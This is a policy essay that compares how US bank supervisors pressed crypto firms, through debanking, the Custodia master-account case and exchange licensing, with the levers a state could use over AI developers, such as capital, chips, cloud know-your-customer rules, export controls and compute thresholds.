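Crypto exchanges need bank accounts to take customers' money, pay them when they sell, and cover rent and wages. Tokens trade around the clock, but the main American systems for moving dollars between banks close at weekends. Silvergate, a small Californian bank, got round this with its Silvergate Exchange Network, which let trading firms and exchanges with Silvergate accounts send each other dollars at any hour, because the bank only had to change its own books. According to Blockworks, the network carried $787.4 billion in 2021 and $563.3 billion in 2022. Signature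 Bank in New York ran a similar network. *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (Kelly and Rose, 2025) describes the two as the most crypto-focused banks in the country. Much of the industry's dollar traffic therefore depended on these two banks, which gave their supervisors power over it.

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their examiners give each bank a confidential rating, and a poor one can raise its deposit insurance premiums and hold up its mergers. Few crypto customers are worth that risk to an ordinary bank, so an examiner may be able to get a bank to drop them by expressing concern, without ordering it to. An exchange that loses its account this way has no official decision to appeal against and may not get an explanation. As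 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2025) point out, federal law does not require banks to explain why they close an account, and forbids them from explaining when the reason is a report of suspicious activity.

### Letters, a warning and a refusal

In November 2021 the OCC told its banks that they needed a letter saying it had no objection before they started certain crypto activities. House Financial Services Committee staff criticise this requirement as red tape. Between March 2022 and May 2023 the FDIC sent 25 "pause letters" to 24 banks under its supervision, asking them to pause their crypto projects, or not to expand them, and to send more information. The letters mainly concerned crypto products that the banks wanted to offer, so they are weak evidence that the FDIC told banks to close exchanges' accounts. The first letters went out before Terra and FTX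 collapsed, so they were not simply a reaction to those failures. Bankregblog's *FDIC IG Report Provides New Details on FDIC's Approach to Crypto* notes that in 2021 the FDIC had planned to give banks clear guidance on what they could do, but changed course the next year. The FDIC inspector general's *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* found that the agency had set no timeframe for replying to the banks and had not told them what would end the review.

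A research firm working for Coinbase sued to get the letters. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the FDIC released 175 documents about its dealings with these banks and others. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said in FDIC (2025) that banks had faced repeated requests for information, months of silence or instructions to stop, and that "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying". This is an opponent's summary, since Hill had criticised the policy before taking over, but the inspector general had found the same open-ended delays in 2023, under the previous leadership.

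On 3 January 2023, two months after FTX went bankrupt, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued a warning, the *Joint Statement on Crypto-Asset Risks to Banking Organizations* (2023). They wrote that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any type of customer, and in the same paragraph expressed "significant safety and soundness concerns" about banks whose business was concentrated in crypto. They did not specify what level of concentration was too high. In *Inside the Biden Admin's Plot to Destroy Silvergate and Debank Crypto*, Carter alleges that supervisors privately told Silvergate to keep crypto to 15 per cent of its deposits, but the article relies partly on confidential sources.

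Later that month the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, one of the Fed's twelve regional banks, denied Custodia Bank a master account, which is a bank's own account with the Federal Reserve. A bank without one has to send payments through another bank or a private network. Wyoming had chartered Custodia to serve crypto companies, and in January 2021 the Kansas City Fed had told Custodia that it was eligible and that there were "no showstoppers". Two years later the Kansas City Fed decided that a bank so narrowly focused on crypto was too risky without federal supervision or stronger controls. Custodia had applied for federal supervision, but the Federal Reserve's board in Washington rejected that application on the same day.

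Custodia argued in court that Congress had entitled every eligible bank to an account, but it lost on appeal in October 2025. In the opinion, which Custodia Bank (2026) attached to its Supreme Court petition, Judge David Ebel reasoned that reserve banks are free to refuse deposits because the law says they "may" receive them. The full appeals court voted seven to three against rehearing the case. Judge Timothy Tymkovich, dissenting in the Tenth Circuit's *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2026), called the denial of an account "akin to a death sentence" and objected that the ruling gave the reserve banks a veto over banks that a state had approved. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit*, 2026), leaving the ruling in place without endorsing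 it.

The Block's *Custodia's five-year fight for a Fed master account effectively ends* (2026) reports that the same Kansas City Fed gave the exchange Kraken a limited master account days before the rehearing vote. Kraken's banking arm has the same type of Wyoming charter as Custodia. The officials and their view of crypto had changed since 2023, although the law on accounts had not.

### Two banks close

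Silvergate turned to crypto customers in 2013, and its assets grew from less than $1 billion in 2017 to more than $16 billion by the end of 2021. Nearly all its deposits were uninsured and earned no interest, so its customers had little reason to stay if they became nervous. After FTX failed in November 2022, they withdrew most of their money. Silvergate (2023) reported that its crypto deposits fell from $11.9 billion at the end of September to $3.8 billion at the end of December. The bank funded the withdrawals by borrowing and then by selling bonds at a loss.

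Silvergate lasted until March 2023, when it admitted doubts about its viability. Coinbase and the stablecoin issuers Circle and Paxos left, and the bank shut its payment network. On 8 March it announced that it would wind down. It repaid its depositors in full, at no cost to the federal insurance fund. Elaine Hetrick, an executive of its parent company, later declared in the bankruptcy case that the bank had survived the run and that regulators had then made its position "untenable", according to American Banker's *Silvergate executive blames Fed, FDIC and OCC for bank's collapse*.

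Signature was about ten times as large and did most of its business outside crypto. On Friday 10 March, the day regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, customers withdrew $18.6 billion, a fifth of Signature's deposits. A few large customers could withdraw that much because the top 0.5 per cent of depositors held 62 per cent of the money, according to a later FDIC count reported by American Banker. New York's financial regulator closed the bank that Sunday. The FDIC inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* puts the estimated loss to the insurance fund at about $2.4 billion. Barney Frank, a former congressman on Signature's board, said regulators had wanted to send an anti-crypto message, which New York's regulator denied. The FDIC sold much of the bank within days, but the sale excluded about $4 billion of deposits from Signature's crypto business.

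### Run risk or unlawful exclusion?

The supervisors' account fits Silvergate best. The run began in November, so the January statement cannot have caused it. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Review of the Supervision of Silvergate Bank* (2023) blames the bank's reliance on one industry, its rapid growth and its weak management, and criticises examiners for acting too late and too gently. Kelly and Rose similarly argue that by March 2023 markets had judged banks built around crypto and venture capital unviable. Hetrick's account may still be partly true. A bank that has lost two-thirds of its main deposits might recover if supervisors are patient, and the January statement gave Silvergate little reason to expect patience.

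Critics called the whole campaign "Operation Choke Point 2.0", after an Obama-era programme in which, they say, officials pressed banks to drop lawful but disfavoured businesses, such as payday lenders and gun sellers. They argue that regulators who could not ban crypto got banks to exclude it instead, without a rule that anyone could challenge. The House committee's staff count at least 30 companies and people who lost accounts. One was Anchorage Digital, a crypto custodian, whose bank gave it 30 days' notice in June 2023 because the bank was not comfortable with transactions by Anchorage's crypto clients.

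This evidence has gaps. The staff's source for the figure of 30 is a podcast interview with Marc Andreessen, an investor in crypto companies, and it is unclear from Anchorage's account whether a supervisor had prompted the bank to act. But secret supervision makes better evidence hard to get, which is part of the critics' complaint. The critics have a stronger case on the FDIC's delays and on Custodia, where the risk of a run is a poor explanation. Custodia's charter barred it from making loans and required it to hold a dollar of cash or similar assets for every dollar of deposits, so it should have been able to repay all its depositors at once. The Kansas City Fed had other worries about Custodia's controls. Still, it is hard to defend refusing a bank for lacking federal supervision on the same day that the federal supervisor refuses to supervise it.

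Supervisors had good reason to fear banks' reliance on crypto deposits, but they discouraged much more than that. They also had a more open procedure available under a Federal Reserve rule that requires certain banks to get approval before changing the general character of their business. The Fed considered applying the rule to Silvergate but decided not to, because it saw taking deposits from crypto firms as ordinary banking. Requiring Silvergate to apply for approval would have let the Fed set conditions before the bank grew.

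### Where the dollars went

The closures made it harder to trade tokens for dollars, at least for a while. The market-data firm Kaiko measured slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get, which widens when there are few buyers. In March 2023, slippage on a $100,000 sale of bitcoin for dollars on Coinbase more than doubled. It barely changed on Binance, an offshore exchange where people mostly traded against the stablecoin USDT.

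Money also moved between stablecoins that month. The supply of USDT, whose issuer was outside the United States, rose from about $71 billion to about $80 billion, while the supply of USDC, issued by the American company Circle, fell from about $43 billion to about $33 billion. Circle had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank, and USDC briefly fell below 90 cents when that bank failed, so supervisors were not the main cause of the shift. The figures show that trading could move quickly to offshore stablecoins, but not how much of the move came from pressure on banks.

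The industry as a whole kept operating. Large exchanges found other banks, and the price of bitcoin rose by about 70 per cent in the first quarter of 2023. Bank supervision had made dollars slower and more expensive for the crypto industry to use, but had not cut off its access to them.

### When may an official press a bank?

The Supreme Court considered similar pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, met executives from the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, Vullo offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA.

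The Court held unanimously that, if the NRA's account was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not threaten companies to punish or suppress the group's speech. Judges distinguish persuasion from threats by looking at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The NRA gained little from its victory because an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages, as the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

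*Vullo* protects speech, so it does not help an exchange much if supervisors pressed its bank because they feared a run. An AI developer might have a better claim. Anthropic, for example, argues publicly about how governments should use its models, and has persuaded one federal judge that the Pentagon abused its power in a dispute over this. If officials urged banks to drop a developer soon after it had criticised them, *Vullo* would be an obvious precedent.

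On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an order against "debanking", meaning closing or refusing accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. It told regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticising banks and to look for banks that had turned such customers away. By December the OCC had dropped reputation risk and was investigating large banks, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *From Operation Chokepoint 2.0 to Fair Banking* (2025). Supervisors were again telling banks which customers to serve, but now they were pressing banks to accept customers rather than drop them. The order would make it awkward for regulators to steer banks away from a lawful AI company, though a later president could revoke it.

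### A model is useful without a buyer

No government has tried to control a frontier developer through its bank, so the comparison with AI from here on is an inference. Most people hold tokens because someone will pay for them. Even a thief with $50 million in stolen bitcoin needs to find an exchange or a buyer before spending most of it on ordinary things. A model, however, is useful to whoever runs it, so someone who uses a downloaded model to write malicious software has what they wanted as soon as the software works, even if no one pays them.

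Banks can therefore still stop some misuse of AI. A fraudster who clones a voice to trick a pensioner has to collect the money, and a bank may block the transfer. Someone who wants to release a pathogen does not need to be paid, so there is no such payment for a bank to block.

An AI developer needs a great deal of money. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). On that measure, revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs of almost $21 billion. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, and an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. Still, at this rate OpenAI depends on investors and lenders to keep going.

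A state could cut off a developer's payments or its capital. If banks and card networks refused to handle its payments, the developer could not collect subscriptions or pay its staff and cloud provider. Its hosted models would probably go offline within weeks or months, depending on how long suppliers gave it credit. If investors and lenders withdrew instead, the developer could keep serving existing models for a time while cutting back on training new ones, because training costs money long before it produces revenue.

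Google depends much less on outside capital. Its parent company, Alphabet, made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from advertising. Alphabet has borrowed to build data centres, but it could fund a large AI programme from its own earnings. A freeze on outside investment would therefore hurt OpenAI badly and might leave Google with fewer competitors. Blocking Alphabet's payments would work in theory, but it would also disrupt the search, email and maps that billions of people use.

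Investors are also easier to replace than banks. FTX's sister company put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. After FTX collapsed, the people running its bankruptcy sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, many of them to an Abu Dhabi fund, and Anthropic kept operating. The United States would need several other governments to cooperate if it wanted to withhold capital from a developer that other investors want to fund.

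The US government has taken a narrower approach to China. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, with a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological data. Unlike the bank supervisors' warnings about crypto, these rules set a numerical threshold that investors can check. But they do not affect a company that needs no American money. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, built its early models with funding from its founder's hedge fund.

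Payment companies have put pressure on a smaller AI business without any government order. Civitai, a website where people share image-making models, lost its card processor in May 2025 because the processor objected to explicit AI images. That month the site banned models made to imitate real people. It also turned to other payment methods, including crypto. The news site 404 Media found that by July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to another site, Hugging Face. Losing card payments may have helped change what Civitai would host, but it did not take the models out of circulation.

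Bank supervisors would also need a lawful reason to act. Crypto deposits could bring down a bank, so watching them was part of the supervisors' job. A dangerous model does not threaten the bank that handles its developer's payroll. Supervisors could, however, reasonably tell a bank to lend less if it had lent too much for data centres whose tenants were losing money. That would slow construction, but the limit would depend on whether borrowers could repay, so it would not stop a profitable developer with a reckless safety record.

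Silvergate could close in an orderly way by selling its bonds and returning the cash to its depositors, but an AI developer that ran out of money would still have its weights. In an American bankruptcy, the priority is usually to raise as much as possible for creditors, and the weights might be the company's most valuable asset. By then, some of the staff who protected them from theft might have left. Before a government cut off a frontier developer's money, it would have to decide who would take charge of the weights. Any copies that people had already downloaded would still run.

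## Are chips and cloud services to AI what banks were to crypto?

When crypto companies lost their banks, tokens kept trading, because a blockchain can run without dollars. AI developers depend far more on chips than crypto did on banks, because they cannot train a model without chips, however much money they have. A state can therefore use chips and cloud services to control the development of new models more tightly than it could use banks to control crypto, though its control weakens once a developer publishes the weights.

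*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for controlling AI through compute. It argued that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Large training runs are detectable because they use buildings full of hardware and a great deal of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a state can deny people access to them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. The supply of chips also depends on a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The paper warned that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and that some small, specialised models might be dangerous too.

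The supply is still concentrated, but much else has changed since 2024. Developers now get more of a model's ability from methods that training compute measures poorly. The United States has dropped one system of chip controls and written another. Nvidia's chief executive has admitted that smugglers are taking its chips to China.

### One training run and one server

American lawmakers have most often used a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for frontier models. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is more realistic. At that rate, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,000 years, to complete the run. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips.

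H100s usually come eight to a server, and each server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the developer has to house 4,000 servers weighing more than 500 tonnes. With cooling and networking, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. The developer would struggle to hide this from the chip supplier, the electricity company or the tax authorities.

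Running the finished model takes much less hardware than training it. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies 700 gigabytes. It fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips, which has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. That server can start answering a question within seconds, though it would need about a thousand years to train the model.

A state can therefore do a lot before and during training, when the developer needs 32,000 chips, but very little after release, when a user needs eight. It keeps some influence over large-scale use, because running a downloaded model as a hundred thousand simultaneous agents requires a data centre, and a cloud provider could notice. That influence doesn't extend to a person who wants help with one weapon, because they need only one copy of the model.

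### Who may buy the chips, and who may rent them?

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend its controls on chip sales beyond China to most of the world through the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that 18 allied countries could buy advanced chips almost freely, most others faced caps, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none. The rule also put the first US export restrictions on model weights, but exempted open-weight models.

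Seven Republican senators objected that buyers would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. Farrell noted the same problem with any chokepoint, since pressure on a hub gives people a reason to build another. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. The repeal also removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). When the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, it did so by letter to one company, and there is still no general rule of that kind.

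US policy on chip sales to China itself is still changing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government allows sales of the H200 case by case. Congress is close to banning sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach that ban and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

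For years, Chinese developers who could not buy American chips could rent them in Singapore or Malaysia and train models on them without a licence. At the time, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat remote use of software or computing power as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and one that already had them has 90 days to get one.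 The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. The rule avoids the old question of whether renting is an export by applying the licence requirement to the chips, which do cross a border.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies don't need these licences if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

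The rule's limit for a large amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule does block a frontier-sized run. But it would not have blocked every important model. DeepSeek reported that training V3, among the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which a customer with 760 chips could match in five months.

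### Customer checks at a bank and at a cloud firm

American banks check customers' identities, report suspicious payments, and automatically report large cash transactions. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury office that makes them available to investigators. Cloud firms have no equivalent general duty, because the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for checks on their foreign customers was still unsettled in the spring of 2026. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow cloud firms to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but not require them to.

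| | US banks | US cloud firms |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Name, address, date of birth and identity number, plus the main owners of most companies | 2024 proposal: similar details for foreign customers |
| Automatic reports | Cash transactions above $10,000 | 2024 proposal: foreign customers who train large models that could aid cyberattacks |
| Reports of suspicion | Compulsory, and the bank may not tell the customer | Cloud Security Act: voluntary |
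| Who receives them | FinCEN | Commerce Department |
| A typical warning sign | A run of cash deposits just under $10,000 | Thousands of linked chips running at full load for weeks, rented by a new company with unclear owners |

The last row of the table matters for the new remote-access rule. People who want to avoid a bank's automatic report often split their cash into deposits of about $9,000 at several branches or banks. Congress made the splitting itself a crime, and FinCEN can spot it because every bank reports to FinCEN. A company that wants more than 760 chips could do the same by renting 700 from each of several cloud firms. The November rule adds together data centres that operate as a single network, but unconnected firms might each see a customer below the limit. Only an office that received reports from all of them could add up the total, and voluntary reporting would leave gaps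 in its records.

A cloud firm can also tell less than a bank about what its customers are doing. A bank knows how much money moved, where it came from and where it went, whereas a cloud firm knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Steady traffic between the chips may suggest a training run. But the firm usually promises not to look at customers' data, and an honest start-up training a medical model can produce the same pattern as a hostile government training a cyber weapon. In practice, the firm would have to base most of its suspicions on who the customer is.

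On the other hand, officials would have far fewer reports to read. Banks and other financial firms send FinCEN more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, and investigators never follow up on most of them. Few customers can afford 32,000 chips, so officials could look at each customer individually.

Customer checks also rely on the checking firm being separate from the customer. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, in data centres it owns, so it would be reporting on itself. Amazon and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in developers that rent from them. For the largest developers, a government would need to require reports directly from the developer and check them against electricity and chip sales.

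### Where did the chips go?

A chipmaker may lose track of a chip once it is sold, whereas a bank sees every payment its customer makes. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had long denied this. Senators asked him mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for its data centres. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang maintained that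 Nvidia had complied with export controls, but said it could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

The testimony shows that chips are smuggled, but not how many. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is about right, that is more than four times the number of chips in the worked example, though spread across many buyers. The range is wide because nobody tracks chips after they are sold.

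The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require AI chips to be tracked. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods that the draft allows: inspections of data centres, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Signals would be the strictest of the three. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not reply that quickly to a computer in Singapore.

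The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the claim rests on his memory. The physics is simple, though, and the harder problems are probably practical, such as what to do about the millions of chips already sold and how to stop smugglers from tampering with the software.

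Location checks would give chipmakers some of the continuing contact with customers that banks have, but would not reveal who was using a chip over the internet. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott complaining that the controls can be evaded through smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. A Chinese developer can use a chip remotely even if it is exactly where its owner says it is, so the controls on sales need the controls on renting as well.

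### How much compute is too much?

Governments also use compute to decide which models a law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3,200 chips running for 90 days at the speed assumed earlier. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. But in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected the compute threshold to matter most in practice, because it gives officials a definite cutoff.

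American proposals have mostly set the threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature chose the same threshold for SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm, and later added a condition that the compute cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and also uses a company's revenue to decide who has the heaviest duties.

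No research shows that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that supporters of SB 1047 meant the figure as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. They accept that laws often use such proxies, but they think this one is poor and getting worse. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. It beat other frontier models at mathematics and programming. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat them on many tests, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

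Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a new model's total should include the compute an older model used to write its training material, or the compute used in a failed attempt that had to be restarted. They also ask what happens if a model above the threshold helps design a more efficient successor that needs less compute. A regulator could answer each question, but different states might answer differently, and developers would have a reason to choose the counting method that kept them below the threshold.

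### Could developers need fewer chips?

The oldest objection to controlling AI through compute is that researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed fell by half every year, the 32,000 chips in the example would shrink to 1,000 in five years, which a medium-sized company could afford. Defenders of compute controls reply that frontier developers use the same discoveries and get further because they have more chips. The most capable models would still come from the largest clusters, and governments would have time to prepare before others caught up. That reply works if the danger comes from being ahead, as in a military contest, but less well if it comes from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, because everyone reaches that level eventually. Compute controls then delay the problem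 by a few years, and how much that helps depends on what governments do in the meantime.

Other gains come after pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers used to devote about 99 per cent of their training compute to this stage. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that later stages took 10 to 20 per cent and expected the share to grow. Models like o1 also improve when they use more compute on each answer. A count of training compute does not include this compute, and the user, not the developer, may decide how much to use.

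Caputo argued in early 2025 that these changes could undermine nearly every major AI law, because those laws rested on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs drive progress. That is a good argument against thresholds but a weaker one against export controls. Extra training and longer thinking both require chips, so a country that cannot get chips loses these gains too. Officials can restrict the supply of chips without predicting which use of compute will matter most.

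Distillation is a harder problem for chip controls because it lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. In January 2025 DeepSeek took several small open-weight models and trained them further on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large R1 model. The small models became much better at mathematics and programming, using a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier training run. A company without many chips could do the same with answers from an American model. The developer of a hosted model can make this harder by limiting accounts that send suspiciously many questions. Distilled models also tend to trail the models they copy, so someone still has to train the original on a large cluster. But a chip control that delays a rival's own training may achieve little if the rival can subscribe to a hosted model and train on its answers.

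A developer could also try to hide a large training run by dividing it among many sites. Chips exchange results constantly during training, so the slower links between distant buildings are an obstacle, but researchers have found methods that need far less communication. Although each site would be harder to notice, 32 sites with 1,000 chips each would still use 32,000 chips that somebody bought or rented. Good sales records and pooled reports from cloud firms would therefore matter more than watching for giant buildings.

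### Should the law cover the company instead of the model?

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. The law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. A covered company's duties would apply to its activities as a whole, including those that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting secret algorithms or guarding against sabotage by its own staff.

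A law that covered OpenAI would have applied to o1-mini without anyone having to calculate how much compute the model took, whereas a law based on FLOP would have missed it. Spending is also easier to check than FLOP, because companies already keep audited accounts. Crypto enforcement offers some support for covering whole companies too. The SEC had to argue about tokens sale by sale, whereas bank supervisors could examine everything Silvergate did because their authority covered the whole bank.

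Silvergate also shows the limits of that authority, since its examiners had it and still acted too late. Officials with the legal right to examine a company also need to know what to look for, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves describe the government as short of technical expertise. They see this shortage partly as a reason for their approach. There is no agreement yet on which properties make a model dangerous, so they want regulation to start by gathering evidence from the few companies likely to encounter those properties first.

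The approach is weaker outside that small group. Spending is also a proxy, and it would miss a small developer that reached a dangerous ability through a clever algorithm or distillation. A large company might split its work among subsidiaries, but tax and banking law have long dealt with that by treating a corporate group as a single company. Foreign developers are a bigger problem, because an American regulator can send examiners into OpenAI but not into DeepSeek. The United States may be able to influence only DeepSeek's access to chips.

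For domestic developers, Ball and Ramakrishnan make the stronger argument. Their trigger is harder to avoid and less likely to go out of date, and it can still use compute as one measure of a company's size. SB 53 already partly takes this approach by combining FLOP with revenue. To cover small developers with dangerous models, lawmakers could borrow from the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it. An American regulator with a similar power over companies could act on test results, however little a company had spent.

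## What did licensing exchanges achieve, and what would a licence for an AI developer require?

A crypto licence covers a whole company, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for frontier AI. The company may not serve customers until a regulator approves it, and the regulator can later withdraw approval. Under US securities law, by contrast, exchanges had usually opened, grown for years and then argued in court about whether they had needed permission.

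New York adopted the BitLicense, the best-known American licence for crypto companies, in June 2015. A company that stores, exchanges or transmits tokens for New Yorkers must apply to the state's Department of Financial Services. It submits fingerprints and background reports on the people who run it, so that officials can reject anyone with a history of fraud. It must also show how it will identify customers and report suspicious transactions, have enough capital to absorb losses, and hold every token it owes to customers without lending or pledging any. Once it has a licence, examiners inspect it at least every two years, and it needs approval before launching a materially new product.

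Other governments have similar requirements. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA), a firm authorised by one member state can operate in all 27. Firms already trading under national law had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to get authorisation. A firm without authorisation may now serve only EU customers who approach it entirely on their own initiative.

| Licence | In force | Minimum capital | Customers' assets |
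|---|---|---|---|
| New York's BitLicense | 2015 | Set firm by firm | Same type and amount as the firm owes, with no lending or pledging |
| Japan's Payment Services Act | 2017, stricter from 2020 | ¥10 million (about $90,000 in 2017) | Cash in trust, at least 95 per cent of tokens offline |
| EU's MiCA | End of 2024 for exchanges | €50,000 to €150,000, or a quarter of yearly fixed overheads if higher | Separate from the firm's own, which may not use them for itself |
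| US GENIUS Act (stablecoin issuers) | By January 2027 | Set by regulators | A dollar of reserves for each dollar of stablecoins |

The fixed capital minimums are tiny compared with what exchanges have lost. In 2018 thieves took about 5,800 times the Japanese minimum from one exchange. Customers therefore depend mostly on the rules in the last column. If an exchange has kept customers' tokens separate from its own, customers can get them back even if the exchange fails.

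### One bitcoin in Tokyo and one offshore

Japan wrote its rules for crypto exchanges after two large losses. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange, failed in February 2014 with about 850,000 bitcoins missing, though it later found 200,000 of them. Its creditors waited ten years to get any bitcoins back. From April 2017, exchanges had to register with Japan's Financial Services Agency. In January 2018, thieves stole about ¥58 billion of tokens from Coincheck, which was trading provisionally while the agency considered its application. Coincheck had kept the tokens in a wallet connected to the internet. It repaid its customers with its own money, and the agency inspected the rest of the industry and suspended several firms. Since May 2020, exchanges have had to keep nearly all customers' tokens offline and back the rest with tokens of their own, and customers have had first claim on both.

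FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, had bought a registered Japanese exchange that April and renamed it FTX Japan. Suppose two customers each had one bitcoin with FTX when it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, one at FTX Japan and the other at the offshore exchange, FTX.com. On 10 November, Japanese regulators had ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan was included in the American bankruptcy, but its lawyers concluded that under Japanese law the customers' assets did not belong to the bankrupt estate. FTX Japan reopened withdrawals on 21 February 2023, and the customer there could withdraw the whole bitcoin.

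The FTX.com customer waited until 18 February 2025 to be repaid. The court had fixed the claim in dollars at bitcoin's price on the day of the bankruptcy, about $16,900, so the estate paid about $20,000 with interest. By then a bitcoin cost about $95,000. Customers with claims above $50,000 waited longer.

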